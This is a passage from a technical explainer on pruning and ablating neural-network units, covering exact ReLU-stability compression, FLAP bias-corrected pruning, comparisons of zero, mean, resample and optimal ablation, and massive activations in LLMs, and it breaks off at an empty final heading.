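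In the first hidden layer, a unit's maximum pre-activation is easy to compute. It is the bias plus the sum of the positive weights, reached when every pixel with a positive weight is 1 and every other pixel is 0. In later layers, adding up the largest possible inputs can overestimate the maximum, because the units of the previous layer may not be able to reach their highest values on the same image. LEO therefore finds the maximum with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit gets a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. A solver then searches for the maximum, or for an upper bound that shows it is below 0.

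LEO deletes units that are always off. If a unit's incoming weights are all 0 and its bias is positive, its output always equals its bias, so LEO folds the unit into the next layer's biases.

An always-on unit is harder to remove because its output varies. But it is linear in its inputs, so LEO can delete it if its incoming weights are a linear combination of those of other always-on units in the layer. For x between −1 and 1, for example, max(0, x + 2) and max(0, 2x + 3) are always on, and

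2x + 3 = 2(x + 2) − 1

If the outgoing weight of the unit computing 2x + 3 is w, LEO can delete that unit, add 2w to the other unit's outgoing weight, and subtract w from the next bias. If every remaining unit in a layer is always on, the whole layer is linear, and LEO can absorb it into the next one. Serra and colleagues don't expect to see this in practice unless the set of inputs is very small. Kumar, Serra and Ramalingam presented an earlier version of the method in *Equivalent and Approximate Transformations of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), where they also point out that narrowing the set of inputs allows more units to be removed.

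Serra and colleagues tested LEO on MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers, training 31 networks for each setting. They trained some with an ℓ1 penalty, which adds the absolute sizes of the weights to the training error and so pushes weights towards 0. The penalty was either moderate or strong, with the strong one five times the moderate one.

| Units per hidden layer | ℓ1 penalty | Accuracy | Hidden units removed |
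|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | none | 96.68% | 0% |
| 25 | moderate | 97.24% | 8.3% |
| 25 | strong | 95.76% | 22% |
| 50 | none | 97.62% | 0% |
| 50 | moderate | 97.81% | 15.1% |
| 50 | strong | 96.05% | 29.4% |
| 100 | none | 98.00% | 0% |
| 100 | moderate | 98.14% | 14.9% |
| 100 | strong | 97.14% | 30.8% |

Without the penalty, LEO found nothing to remove. The test is demanding because the allowed images include every pattern of random noise as well as the digits. The penalty helps by making a unit's weights far smaller than its bias, so the sign of the bias determines whether the unit is on or off. Networks trained with the moderate penalty were smaller and slightly more accurate than those trained without it.

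Every unit LEO removed was always off. The widest networks trained with the strong penalty also had many always-on units, about 36 in the first layer and 58 in the second, but LEO could not merge any of them. A layer with n inputs can have up to n always-on units with linearly independent weights, and both layers had fewer than n. The first layer has 784 inputs, and the second still had about 63 inputs after LEO removed units from the first.

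### A faster proof, and where it stops

LEO solves optimisation problems for each unit, which takes minutes even for these small networks. In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) test all the units with a single problem. Two inputs are enough to show that a unit is unstable, one that turns it on and one that turns it off. Their algorithm first runs the training images through the network and rules out every unit they show to be unstable. It then searches for new inputs that put the remaining units in states not yet seen. When the solver proves that no such input exists, the remaining units must be stable.

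The median speed-up over the earlier method was 83 times on MNIST and 183 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The researchers could therefore test networks with two hidden layers of 800 units or five of 100. On sufficiently large MNIST networks, they could remove about 20% of the units and 40% of the connections while matching the accuracy of networks trained without a penalty. They say the method still can't handle very large networks.

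The results also show that weight size is an unreliable guide to which connections matter. Some of the connections removed with a stably inactive unit had no effect because the unit was never on, yet their weights were so large that pruning by weight size would have reached them only after removing 99% of all connections.

For larger networks, the paper considers skipping the proof and relying on the training images alone. This doesn't guarantee that a unit is stable, but only about 1% of the units that looked stable on the training images were unstable on the test images.

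*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) gives up exactness in a different way. It shifts the biases of units that are almost always off or almost always on until they are always one or the other. It then estimates the average change in the layer's outputs, adjusts the next layer's biases to compensate, and deletes the units that are now always off. This adjustment is a form of folding, applied to the change in a unit's output rather than to the output itself.

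### Networks whose inputs are all known

For some networks, recording a unit's activation on every training input is enough to prove whether it is constant. A coordinate network, for example, stores a single image by mapping each pixel's position to its colour. Training uses every pixel position, and reproducing the image uses the same positions, so there are no unseen inputs.

Hekal, Kim and Rocha Neto (2026), in *A Piecewise-Linear Activation Function for Implicit Neural Representations*, use this fact to certify units as inactive. They record each unit's lowest and highest pre-activations over all pixels. A ReLU unit is inactive if its highest pre-activation is at most 0. The paper also introduces JaSIN, a zigzag activation that is exactly 0 outside a fixed interval around 0. A JaSIN unit is inactive if the range of its pre-activations lies entirely outside that interval. The certificate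 can become invalid during training because the weights of earlier layers keep changing, but after training it is final.

The researchers stored 24 photographs in networks with five hidden layers of 256 units. They measured image quality in decibels, where higher is better.

| Activation function | Image quality | Units removed | Parameters removed | Decoding speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided triangle | 27.33 dB | 57.8% | 83.6% | 3.22 times |
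| ReLU | 23.98 dB | 41.6% | 70.3% | 2.03 times |
| JaSIN, four oscillations | 37.28 dB | 1.5% | 1.8% | unchanged |

Removing the inactive units left the images unchanged, up to rounding. The share of parameters removed is larger than the share of units removed because most weights connect two hidden layers, and removing the unit at either end of such a weight also removes the weight.

The networks that lost the most units had also stored the images worst, so the high compression figures partly reflect capacity that training had failed to use. The best JaSIN network had almost no units that could be removed.

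For comparison, Hekal and colleagues removed the same number of units from each layer but chose those with the smallest outgoing weights. This worsened performance by 1.1 to 11.9 dB. The largest loss was in the JaSIN network with four oscillations, where they removed only 1.5% of the units.

As the paper notes, the guarantee doesn't apply to tasks with unseen inputs. Even for a coordinate network, drawing the image at a higher resolution would use positions between the original pixels, and the certificate doesn't cover those positions.

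### Approximate folding in language models

Language models are too large for these proofs, and their units are rarely constant anyway. But many units vary little enough that folding them causes only a small error. An, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, used this to shrink LLaMA, an early family of open language models from Meta. Their method, FLAP, runs the model on a set of calibration texts and records the mean and variance of each unit's output. It gives each unit i a fluctuation score:

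scoreᵢ = (variance of hᵢ) · (w₁ᵢ² + w₂ᵢ² + … + wₘᵢ²)

The second factor is the sum of unit i's m squared outgoing weights. The score is the average squared error caused by folding unit i into the biases, summed over the units it feeds.

FLAP removes the units with the lowest scores and folds their means into the next layer:

new bⱼ = bⱼ + Σ wⱼᵢ · (mean of hᵢ), summed over the removed units i

FLAP treats attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, the same way, but removes all of a head's outputs together. Typical scores differ greatly between layers, so FLAP first rescales the scores to have the same mean and spread in every layer. It can then use a single ranking to set how much to remove from each part of the model.

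The score handles the example network better than variance or weight size alone.

| Unit | Variance | Squared outgoing weight | Fluctuation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.238 | 1 | 0.238 |
| 2 | 0.238 | 1 | 0.238 |
| 3 | 0.00000003 | 4 | 0.00000012 |
| 4 | 0.668 | 0 | 0 |

It correctly ranks units 4 and 3 first for removal. Unlike variance, it doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of a ReLU unit. But it scores each unit separately, so it doesn't show that units 1 and 2 are copies.

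An and colleagues compared FLAP with Wanda-sp, their adaptation of an earlier method. Wanda-sp scores a unit by the size of its output and outgoing weights, so it would rank unit 3 in the example as the most important because its output is large. This ranking makes sense if we delete the unit without any correction, but not if we fold its mean into the bias.

The table below gives perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Lower is better.

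| Share pruned | Wanda-sp | FLAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.62 | 12.62 |
| 20% | 22.12 | 14.62 |
| 30% | 38.88 | 17.62 |
| 50% | 366.43 | 31.80 |

FLAP needed no retraining and took three to five minutes on one graphics processor. With half the model pruned, text generation was 66% faster, but average accuracy on seven common-sense tests fell from 63.25% to 50.37%. At 20% pruning, Wanda-sp scored slightly higher than FLAP on these tests (63.35% against 62.08%), despite its worse perplexity.

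Some of FLAP's advantage comes from parts of the method other than its score. When the researchers used a Wanda-style score but kept FLAP's bias correction and its way of dividing the pruning between layers, perplexity at 50% pruning was 34.09, close to FLAP's 31.80. They also ran FLAP with and without the bias correction and found that the correction lowered perplexity, with a larger benefit as they pruned more of the model.

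*Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) tested pruning with and without the correction on two other models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA2-7B, and found that the correction did not always improve performance. The correction also depends on the calibration texts, since these determine the means. *DIVE into MoE* (2025) found that changing these texts altered the perplexity of FLAP's pruned models by up to 9.90.

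### What a constant can't replace

Several later methods keep the bias correction. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) removes the units with the lowest variance and folds their means into the bias. According to the paper, folding saves twice as much computation as inserting the means at run time, because it shrinks the weight matrices on both sides of the removed units. *Improving Generalization in LLM Structured Pruning via Function-Aware Neuron Grouping* (2025) groups units by function, prunes within each group, and then applies a single correction for the layer. *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) combines FLAP's score with calibration texts from more varied sources. It also prunes in several rounds to account for how earlier removals affect later ones.

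Other recent methods replace the constant with a value that depends on the input. *CORP* (2026) uses a linear formula to estimate the removed units' outputs from those of the remaining units. It then builds the formula into the remaining weights and biases, so the pruned network needs no extra units.

For a single removed unit, the average squared error from deleting it with no correction is

(sum of squared outgoing weights) · (mean² + variance)

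The mean² term comes from the unit's average output, and the variance term comes from how much its output changes from input to input. Folding the average output into the bias removes the mean² term but leaves the variance term unchanged. The linear formula also removes the part of the variance that can be predicted from the remaining units.

In the example network, deleting unit 3 alone gives an average squared error of about 4.0, and folding its mean contribution into the bias reduces the error to 0.00000012. Deleting unit 2 gives an error of 0.238. Folding doesn't reduce this error because unit 2's mean is 0 and all the error comes from variation in its output. But unit 1 predicts unit 2's output perfectly, so doubling unit 1's outgoing weight removes the error. Sietsma and Dow's two rules cover the extreme cases of this calculation, a unit with constant output and a unit whose output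 other units predict perfectly.

*TriSP* (2026) deliberately omits FLAP's bias correction. After pruning, it repairs the model by training small added matrices called LoRA adapters. The paper argues that these learn a correction that varies with the input and includes anything a fixed bias could provide. However, this requires further training, which FLAP was designed to avoid.

*COEC* (2026) compares its correction with FLAP's bias on six newer models. With 30% of each model pruned, COEC had lower perplexity on all six, including 10.86 against 11.89 on Llama-3.1-8B, and higher accuracy on five. With 10% to 20% pruned, FLAP's bias was still competitive on perplexity. This fits the fact that a constant can't reproduce changes in a unit's output. Light pruning can be limited to units that hardly vary, but heavier pruning has to remove units whose outputs change with the input.

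## What different ways of removing a unit measure

Deleting unit 3 of the example network makes the network label every input negative, while folding the unit's mean into the bias hardly changes the network's output. Both operations remove the unit, but deletion replaces its output with 0 and folding replaces it with the mean, 0.99984. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists three choices that researchers often leave implicit when they report an ablation: the replacement value, the metric, and the reference distribution, meaning the inputs that supply the averages or samples.

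### The ablation loss gap

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure the damage from an ablation by the *ablation loss gap*. Write f(x) for the network's normal output on input x, and f(x; a) for its output when a unit's value is a instead of the usual h(x). Then

gap = average over inputs x of L(f(x; a), f(x))

where L measures how far apart two outputs are. For language models L is usually the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The comparison is with the network's own normal output, so a unit that makes the network's answers worse can still have a large gap.

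The methods differ only in the choice of a.

| Ablation | Value that replaces h(x) | Depends on x? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | no |
| Mean | the average of h over the reference inputs | no |
| Resample | h(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random | no |
| Counterfactual | h(π(x)), where π(x) is an edited copy of x | yes |
| Optimal | a*, the constant with the smallest gap | no |
| Peak | the most common value of h | no |

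Counterfactual ablation needs a rule π that edits the prompt to remove the information relevant to a task and keep the rest. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the rule replaces the names with other random names. Someone has to invent a rule for each task, and some tasks may not have a good one. Li and Janson call this a *partial* ablation because the edited prompt shares most of its words with the original. An ablation is *total* if the unit's replacement value does not depend on the input.

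Optimal ablation has no closed-form expression for the constant a*. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust a* by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed.

### Deletion and spoofing

Replacing a unit's output can do damage in two ways. *Deletion* removes information about the input that later layers would have used. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information. The new value may make later layers treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with other units' outputs and put later layers into states that never occurred in training.

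Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information were removed and the classifier adjusted sensibly, it would give each label a probability of 0.5, for a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead supplies its value for the other input, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label, and the divergence is infinite.

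The same thing happens in the example network.

| Unit | Accuracy after zero, mean and resample ablation | Average squared error after zero, mean and resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (or 2) | about 100%, about 100%, 75% | 0.238, 0.238, 0.477 |
| 3 | 50%, about 100%, about 100% | 4.0, 0.00000012, 0.00000023 |
| 4 | unchanged | 0, 0, 0 |

Setting unit 1 to 0 leaves the sign of the output right almost everywhere, because unit 2 still supplies it. Resampling unit 1 instead adds tanh(x′) to the output, where x′ is an unrelated input. The sign is then wrong whenever x′ has the opposite sign to x and a larger magnitude, which happens a quarter of the time. Both ablations remove all the information unit 1 carries about x, so the drop to 75% correct signs under resampling is due to spoofing, the insertion of misleading information about x.

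For unit 3, the harmful replacement is 0, which the unit would output only at x = 5, far outside the network's range. Zero ablation reduces accuracy from about 100% to 50%, even though the unit's output hardly varies.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains the contrast by splitting a component's output into its mean and its deviation from the mean. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. In the example network, where a unit's output enters a weighted sum, zero ablation produces the same squared error as deleting the unit without correction, and mean ablation produces the same as folding it into the bias. Resampling produces twice the squared error of mean ablation because the original and replacement values vary independently. A constant unit has zero variance, so neither mean nor resample ablation can detect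 the level it supplies.

The same correspondence holds in language models. Most of these are transformers, whose components add their outputs to a running total. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) point out in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* that zero ablation there is equivalent to deleting a component, and mean ablation to replacing it with a bias term. A unit with a large zero gap and a tiny mean gap, such as unit 3, can therefore be removed if a constant equal to its mean output takes its place.

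The mean also depends on the reference inputs. If x ranged from −10 to 10, unit 3's mean would be 0.5, because the unit outputs nearly −1 for most x above 5. With 0.5 inserted and test inputs between −1 and 1, the network would mislabel every x from 0 to about 0.55, giving an accuracy of 73%.

### Why the optimal gap is the smallest

Li and Janson prove that no total ablation has a smaller gap than optimal ablation. Let g(a) be the gap when the replacement is the constant a, and let a* be the constant that minimises g. Now take any replacement A that is independent of the input, possibly a random one. Independence means that inputs paired with a particular value a are no different from inputs in general, so their average loss is g(a). The overall gap for A is therefore the average of g(A) over the values A takes. An average can't be lower than the minimum, so

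gap for A = average of g(A) ≥ g(a*)

Zero, mean, peak and resample ablation are all covered. Counterfactual ablation isn't, because its replacement depends on x.

Li and Janson conclude that any excess over the optimal gap comes from spoofing, since the optimal constant causes less damage than the other replacements and reveals no more about the input. The optimal gap may still contain some spoofing, because no constant is neutral if every possible value of a component strongly suggests some particular input.

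### The test on GPT-2 small

To see how much this matters in practice, Li and Janson ablated the 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time on indirect object identification, the task of completing prompts like the one about Mary and John with the right name. They used counterfactual ablation as the benchmark because swapping only the names keeps conflicts with other components small.

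| Ablation | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two methods rank the components in the same order of importance. By Li and Janson's reasoning, spoofing accounts for at least 89% of the median component's gap under zero ablation and at least 67% under mean ablation.

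The optimal gap can't exceed those of the other total ablations, so only the size of the difference is informative. The rank correlations are weaker evidence because they show that optimal ablation agrees with counterfactual ablation, which is itself only one choice of replacement. The test also covers a single task on one small model, and its components are whole heads and blocks, each with many units.

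Li and Janson also searched for *circuits*, small parts of a network that can do a task while everything outside them is ablated. With 1,000 connections kept, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a gap 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. They then compared a circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand with circuits found automatically. Under optimal ablation, the best automatically found circuit of the same size had a gap 29% lower than the hand-made one. Under the other methods, even automatically found circuits with fewer connections had gaps 84–85% lower. If the hand-made circuit contains the important parts, spoofing by the ablated components would explain why it scores so badly under the other methods.

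Li and Janson acknowledge that the gaps could also be low because optimised constants activate mechanisms that the model didn't previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity.

### A unit whose mean is a value it never takes

Mean ablation works well for unit 3 because the next step is a plain sum. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant when the loss is squared error and the output depends linearly on the component, with coefficients unrelated to the component's value. Otherwise the mean can be an arbitrarily bad choice.

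Take a unit h that outputs −1 on half of the inputs and +1 on the other half, such as tanh(10x) when x is −1 or 1. Its mean is 0, a value it never outputs. Suppose the next layer contains two ReLU units, max(0, h) and max(0, −h), and the network adds their outputs. The sum is |h|, which is 1 on every input, so the network's output doesn't depend on which of its two values h takes. But if h is 0, both ReLU units output 0 and the sum falls to 0.

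| Replacement for h | Squared error if the network outputs h | Squared error if the network outputs the absolute value of h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero and mean ablation) | 1 | 1 |
| +1 or −1 | 2 | 0 |
| h on another random input | 2 | 0 |

In the last column, zero and mean ablation both make the unit look important, while optimal and resample ablation correctly show that the network doesn't need the variation in h. An engineer could treat the unit as a constant +1 and fold it into the next layer's biases without any error. In the middle column, where the output is linear in h, the mean is the best constant replacement even though the unit never takes that value.

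### Peak ablation

Some units in real networks have activation distributions with two peaks. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, show one in RoBERTa, a language model that fills in hidden words, where neither peak is at zero. They suggest that a unit has a default value when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that a replacement value adds more noise the further it is from that default.

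Their method, peak ablation, sorts a unit's recorded outputs into bins of equal width and replaces the output with the midpoint of the bin containing the most outputs. For a unit with one narrow peak, this value is close to the mean. For the two-valued unit, it is −1 or +1. That replacement is right if the network uses the absolute value of h, but not if it uses h itself.

Pochinkov and colleagues tested the method on three language models and ViT, an image classifier. The units were elements of the attention heads' outputs, before the attention layer's final weights, and had no activation function of their own. They ablated randomly chosen units in steps of 10% until none remained, and repeated this with three random selections. The table gives accuracy with half the units ablated.

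| Model | No ablation | Peak | Mean | Zero | Best resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.05% | 44.54% | 42.39% | 41.77% | 29.90% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.05% | 51.30% | 49.71% | 48.03% | 27.01% |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.04% | 52.55% | 51.10% | 48.69% | 24.83% |
| ViT Base | 80.32% | 47.72% | 48.65% | 48.65% | 39.29% |

Peak ablation did best on the three language models, beating mean ablation by one to two percentage points. It did not do best on ViT, where the choice of units mattered far more than the choice among peak, mean and zero ablation. With 90% of RoBERTa's units ablated, it did worst, at 6.37% accuracy, compared with 10.46% for mean ablation and 11.20% for zero ablation.

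The small margins are unsurprising, since most of the units had symmetric outputs centred on zero, which makes all three constants nearly the same. Resampling did much worse partly because Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacement values from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels, whereas Li and Janson took them from other prompts for the same task.

### Zero and mean ablation in newer models

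Later comparisons suggest that the choice between zero and mean ablation matters less in many newer language models than in GPT-2. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) ablated the 1% of units that responded most selectively to grammar. Across grammatical tests, the performance losses from the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in most models, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2.

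The correlations were high in models whose mean activations were around 0.0001 or smaller, because zero and mean ablation inserted almost the same value. In GPT-2, the means often differed from 0, so the large difference Li and Janson found between the two ablations may partly reflect their choice of model. Even where means are typically near zero, a few units can have enormous constant outputs, which the next section discusses.

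*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar results for attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating the five heads most important for school mathematics problems lowered the score by 40.6 with zeros and 36.3 with means. This difference was smaller than the variation between random subsets of the data. Even in GPT-2 small, the same component can rank highest under different methods. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided that model into 24 groups of components and tested its recall of facts. The first feed-forward layer ranked highest with zeros, means and values from another prompt.

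Tests that replace a unit's activation with a constant agree less reliably with tests that replace it with its value from another input. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared methods that estimate the importance of components without ablating each one. Some gradient-based methods did well when the test inserted values from a second input, but not nearly as well when it inserted zeros.

### Which replacement recent circuit studies use

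Recent circuit studies differ in what they substitute for a removed component. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation as a deliberately aggressive test of what happens when a group of heads is completely off. It treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the group under complete removal. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also used zero ablation, on six tasks in five models. They found that ablating the heads and feed-forward blocks in one task's circuit harmed other tasks about as much as its own. Their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) uses mean ablation as its main test and zero ablation as a harsher check. Its measure of how well the selected heads work alone varied more under zero ablation.

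*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of locating circuits, uses counterfactual values, which are the values a component takes on an edited input, and keeps mean and optimal ablation as baselines. The argument for counterfactual values is that each component then takes only values it would really produce on some input. The drawback is that the edited input largely defines the task. For example, if the edit replaces one name with a random one, the test becomes whether the model chooses the correct name over a random name.

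Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, chose the mean for a related reason. They trained small models on Python code, with most weights fixed at 0, and looked for the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks. They held everything outside the circuit at its average over the training data. One task is to predict whether ".add" or "+=" follows a variable's name, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so the parts of the model that copy the name have the same values in both. A counterfactual test swaps values between the two prompts, which changes nothing in those parts, so the test leaves the copying step out of the circuit.

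Resample and counterfactual ablation, which replace a unit's value with its value on another input, would miss unit 3 in the same way. Its output is almost 1 for every x, so the swap barely changes it.

### The objection that ablation creates abnormal states

If ablation puts a network in a state that no real input produces, the network's behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention, not only replacing a unit's value with a constant, push internal values outside their natural distribution. The paper calls this change harmless when it doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious when it activates a normally unused pathway.

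Distance from normal values is an obvious warning sign, but it can't separate the two cases by itself. Setting unit 4 of the example network to 1,000 takes it far outside its range but has no effect, because its outgoing weight is 0. The two-valued unit is never more than 1 away from 0, yet setting it to 0 can break the network. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason, so a proposed warning sign can't be tested against known answers.

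Li and Janson reply that abnormal states are nearly unavoidable. The other units in a layer usually determine a unit's value almost exactly, so changing one unit alone produces a combination that never occurs. Units 1 and 2 in the example are always equal, and resampling unit 1 breaks that equality even if the new value is normal for unit 1. This also limits the argument for counterfactual values, which are realistic for each component separately but may not be realistic together. Li and Janson instead judge a replacement by whether it misleads later layers. An abnormal value is harmless if it has the same effect on later layers as the original, but a normal value from the wrong input can do a lot of harm.

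Studies of input features sometimes avoid impossible combinations by sampling a replacement value that is plausible given all the other features. For unit 1, the only value consistent with unit 2 is the original one, so this method would leave unit 1 unchanged.

Gao and colleagues offer a different defence, arguing that abnormal values outside a circuit matter only if the circuit depends on them, and that such values should harm performance much more often than help it. A circuit that works despite them has therefore passed a fairly hard test. By the same reasoning, a small gap for a single unit is more informative than a large one, which may be mostly due to spoofing. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* notes an exception, in which a set of heads scores well under zero ablation because the zeros removed other heads that were interfering. Gao and colleagues also concede that replacing ablated parts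 with random values from the training data would be a stricter test, and that it was much harder for their circuits to pass.

Another response is to add a control, as Li and Subramani do by comparing each circuit with a random set of the same number and types of components. They can then subtract the damage that any ablation of that size would cause. That damage can be large. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean ablation of the selected units lowered performance by 7.88% on average, and mean ablation of random units lowered it by 5.82%.

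*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) controls for the size of the disturbance by comparing activations inserted at two neighbouring positions in the text. Both insertions caused small changes of almost equal size, but one restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence and the other restored none. The paper concludes that general disruption can't explain the effect. The control rules out the size of the change as the cause, but two changes of equal size can point in different directions, and later layers may be sensitive to only one of them.

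Training a network with dropout can also make it tolerate ablation. Dropout sets random units to 0 during training, so later layers learn to treat 0 as missing information, and zero ablation then measures deletion more accurately. But this method can't be used to find out what a unit does in a network already trained without dropout, because retraining produces a different network. Li and Janson also expect dropout to spread the same computation over more units, which would make each one look less important.

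## Constant activations that a network cannot do without

The output of unit 3 in the example network hardly varies, but the network fails if that output is set to zero. Training produces similar signals in large language models. The clearest examples are *massive activations*, a few extremely large values that stay almost the same whatever the input text.

A transformer's running total is a list of several thousand numbers for each token. A massive activation is one number, or coordinate, in that list at one token. It is not the output of a single hidden unit, because many hidden units can add to the same coordinate.

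*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) describes the phenomenon in several model families. It defines an activation as massive if its absolute value is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median at that layer.

### Size and spread

In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations at each layer, and at most four are massive. They occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly in the output of layer 2 and keep nearly the same values until layer 30.

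Over 100 long texts, the largest activation averaged 2,556.8, with a standard deviation of 141.0, about 5.5% of the mean. The median activation averaged 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

The massive activation has a variance of about 20,000, compared with 0.09 for the ordinary one, so a ranking by variance would put it near the top. It is constant only relative to its own size, but relative variation is what matters here because attention layers rescale each token's activations before using them.

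### Replacing the constant with zero or with its mean

Sun and colleagues changed the massive activations only at the layer where they first appear, then let the rest of the computation run as usual. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
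|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Three of the tests offer two answers and the other two usually offer four, so guessing would score about 40%. Setting at most four numbers to zero therefore left the smaller model no better than chance, while setting them to their means changed almost nothing.

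As a control, the researchers set the same number of ordinary activations to zero, which did no harm. This is a weak control because it matches the number of changes but not their size. Changing an activation from 2,557 to zero is a change more than 10,000 times larger than changing one from 0.2 to zero. Replacing the massive activations with their means provides better evidence. This removes any information they carry about the particular text, and the model works as well as before, so the damage from zeroing them must come from losing their average value.

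The result depends on which mean the researchers use, because coordinate 1415 is nearly constant across texts at the first token but varies enormously from token to token within a text. They averaged each massive activation over different texts at the places where it occurs. A single value of 2,557 adds only about 0.6 to the average over every token of a 4,096-token text, so inserting that average at the first token would be almost the same as inserting zero.

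Sun and colleagues found the same behavior in some vision transformers that have *registers*, extra learned tokens that earlier researchers thought collected information about the whole image. They replaced every register's values at every layer with averages over 10,000 images. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four models, so image-specific information in the registers contributed little to classification.

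### How the constant acts through attention

An attention head computes three vectors for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It scores the token's query against the keys of that token and all earlier tokens. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values.

Before this happens, the model rescales the token's list h to a standard size. In the LLaMA models, leaving out some learned scaling factors, the rescaled list is

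√d · h / (length of h)

where d is the number of coordinates, 4,096 in LLaMA2-7B. Suppose a token has the two typical massive values, 2,557 and −1,507, and that its other coordinates are all about 0.2 in size. The length of h is then about 2,968, and rescaling turns the massive values into 55.1 and −32.5 and the others into about 0.004. For a token whose coordinates are all about 0.2, rescaling would instead give values of about 1. The massive activations therefore almost erase everything else about their token.

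Rescaling also explains why variation in the two massive values is harmless. Sun and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 5.5% of the mean for each, as expected if they rise and fall together. If both rise by 5.5%, the rescaled values are still 55.1 and −32.5.

The head computes the token's key and value from this nearly fixed list, so they hardly depend on the text. In the models that Sun and colleagues examined, the keys of these special tokens tended to score slightly above zero and the keys of other tokens below zero. Softmax magnifies such differences when it turns scores into weights. If the first token scores 1 and nine others score −3 each, the first token gets 86% of the weight. Researchers use the term *attention sink* for a token that draws this much attention regardless of its meaning.

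If C is the set of tokens with massive activations, the head's output for a token can be split into two parts:

output = Σ pᵢvᵢ over tokens in C + Σ pᵢvᵢ over all other tokens

Here pᵢ is the weight on token i and vᵢ is its value. Sun and colleagues found that the first sum was nearly identical across tokens and very similar across texts. It therefore acts like a bias added to the attention output.

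Because the attention weights add up to 1, the sink also takes weight away from other tokens. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) emphasise this effect in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, noting that when the sink's value is close to zero, a head that attends mainly to the sink adds almost nothing to a token's representation, so the sink can effectively switch the head off for that token.

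### Training a network with the bias built in

If massive activations exist to supply a bias, a network that already has one should not need them. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving each attention head one extra learned key and value, which act like an additional token that is the same in every text.

Three small GPT-2 models reached the same performance: a standard one, one trained with an extra token at the start of its input, and one trained with the extra keys and values. Massive activations disappeared only in the third. This is direct evidence that the activations functioned as a parameter, at least in GPT-2.

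Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with mixed results. The extra keys and values again shrank the massive activations in GPT-2, but the model scored lower on a common-sense test throughout training. The sink moved to the extra key, which now received much of the heads' attention. Adding these parameters also doesn't guarantee that training will use them. In a LLaMA-style model with a billion parameters, the largest activation rose slightly, from 1,416 to 1,512, and average accuracy fell from 50.3% to 49.6%.

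Owen and colleagues did remove massive activations from the larger model by replacing its normalisation with a scaled tanh function and controlling the spread of its weights during training. Its largest activation was then only 45, and its accuracy matched the original model's 50.3%. A trained model may collapse without its massive activations even though the same kind of model can learn to work without them.

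### Models that tolerate zeroing

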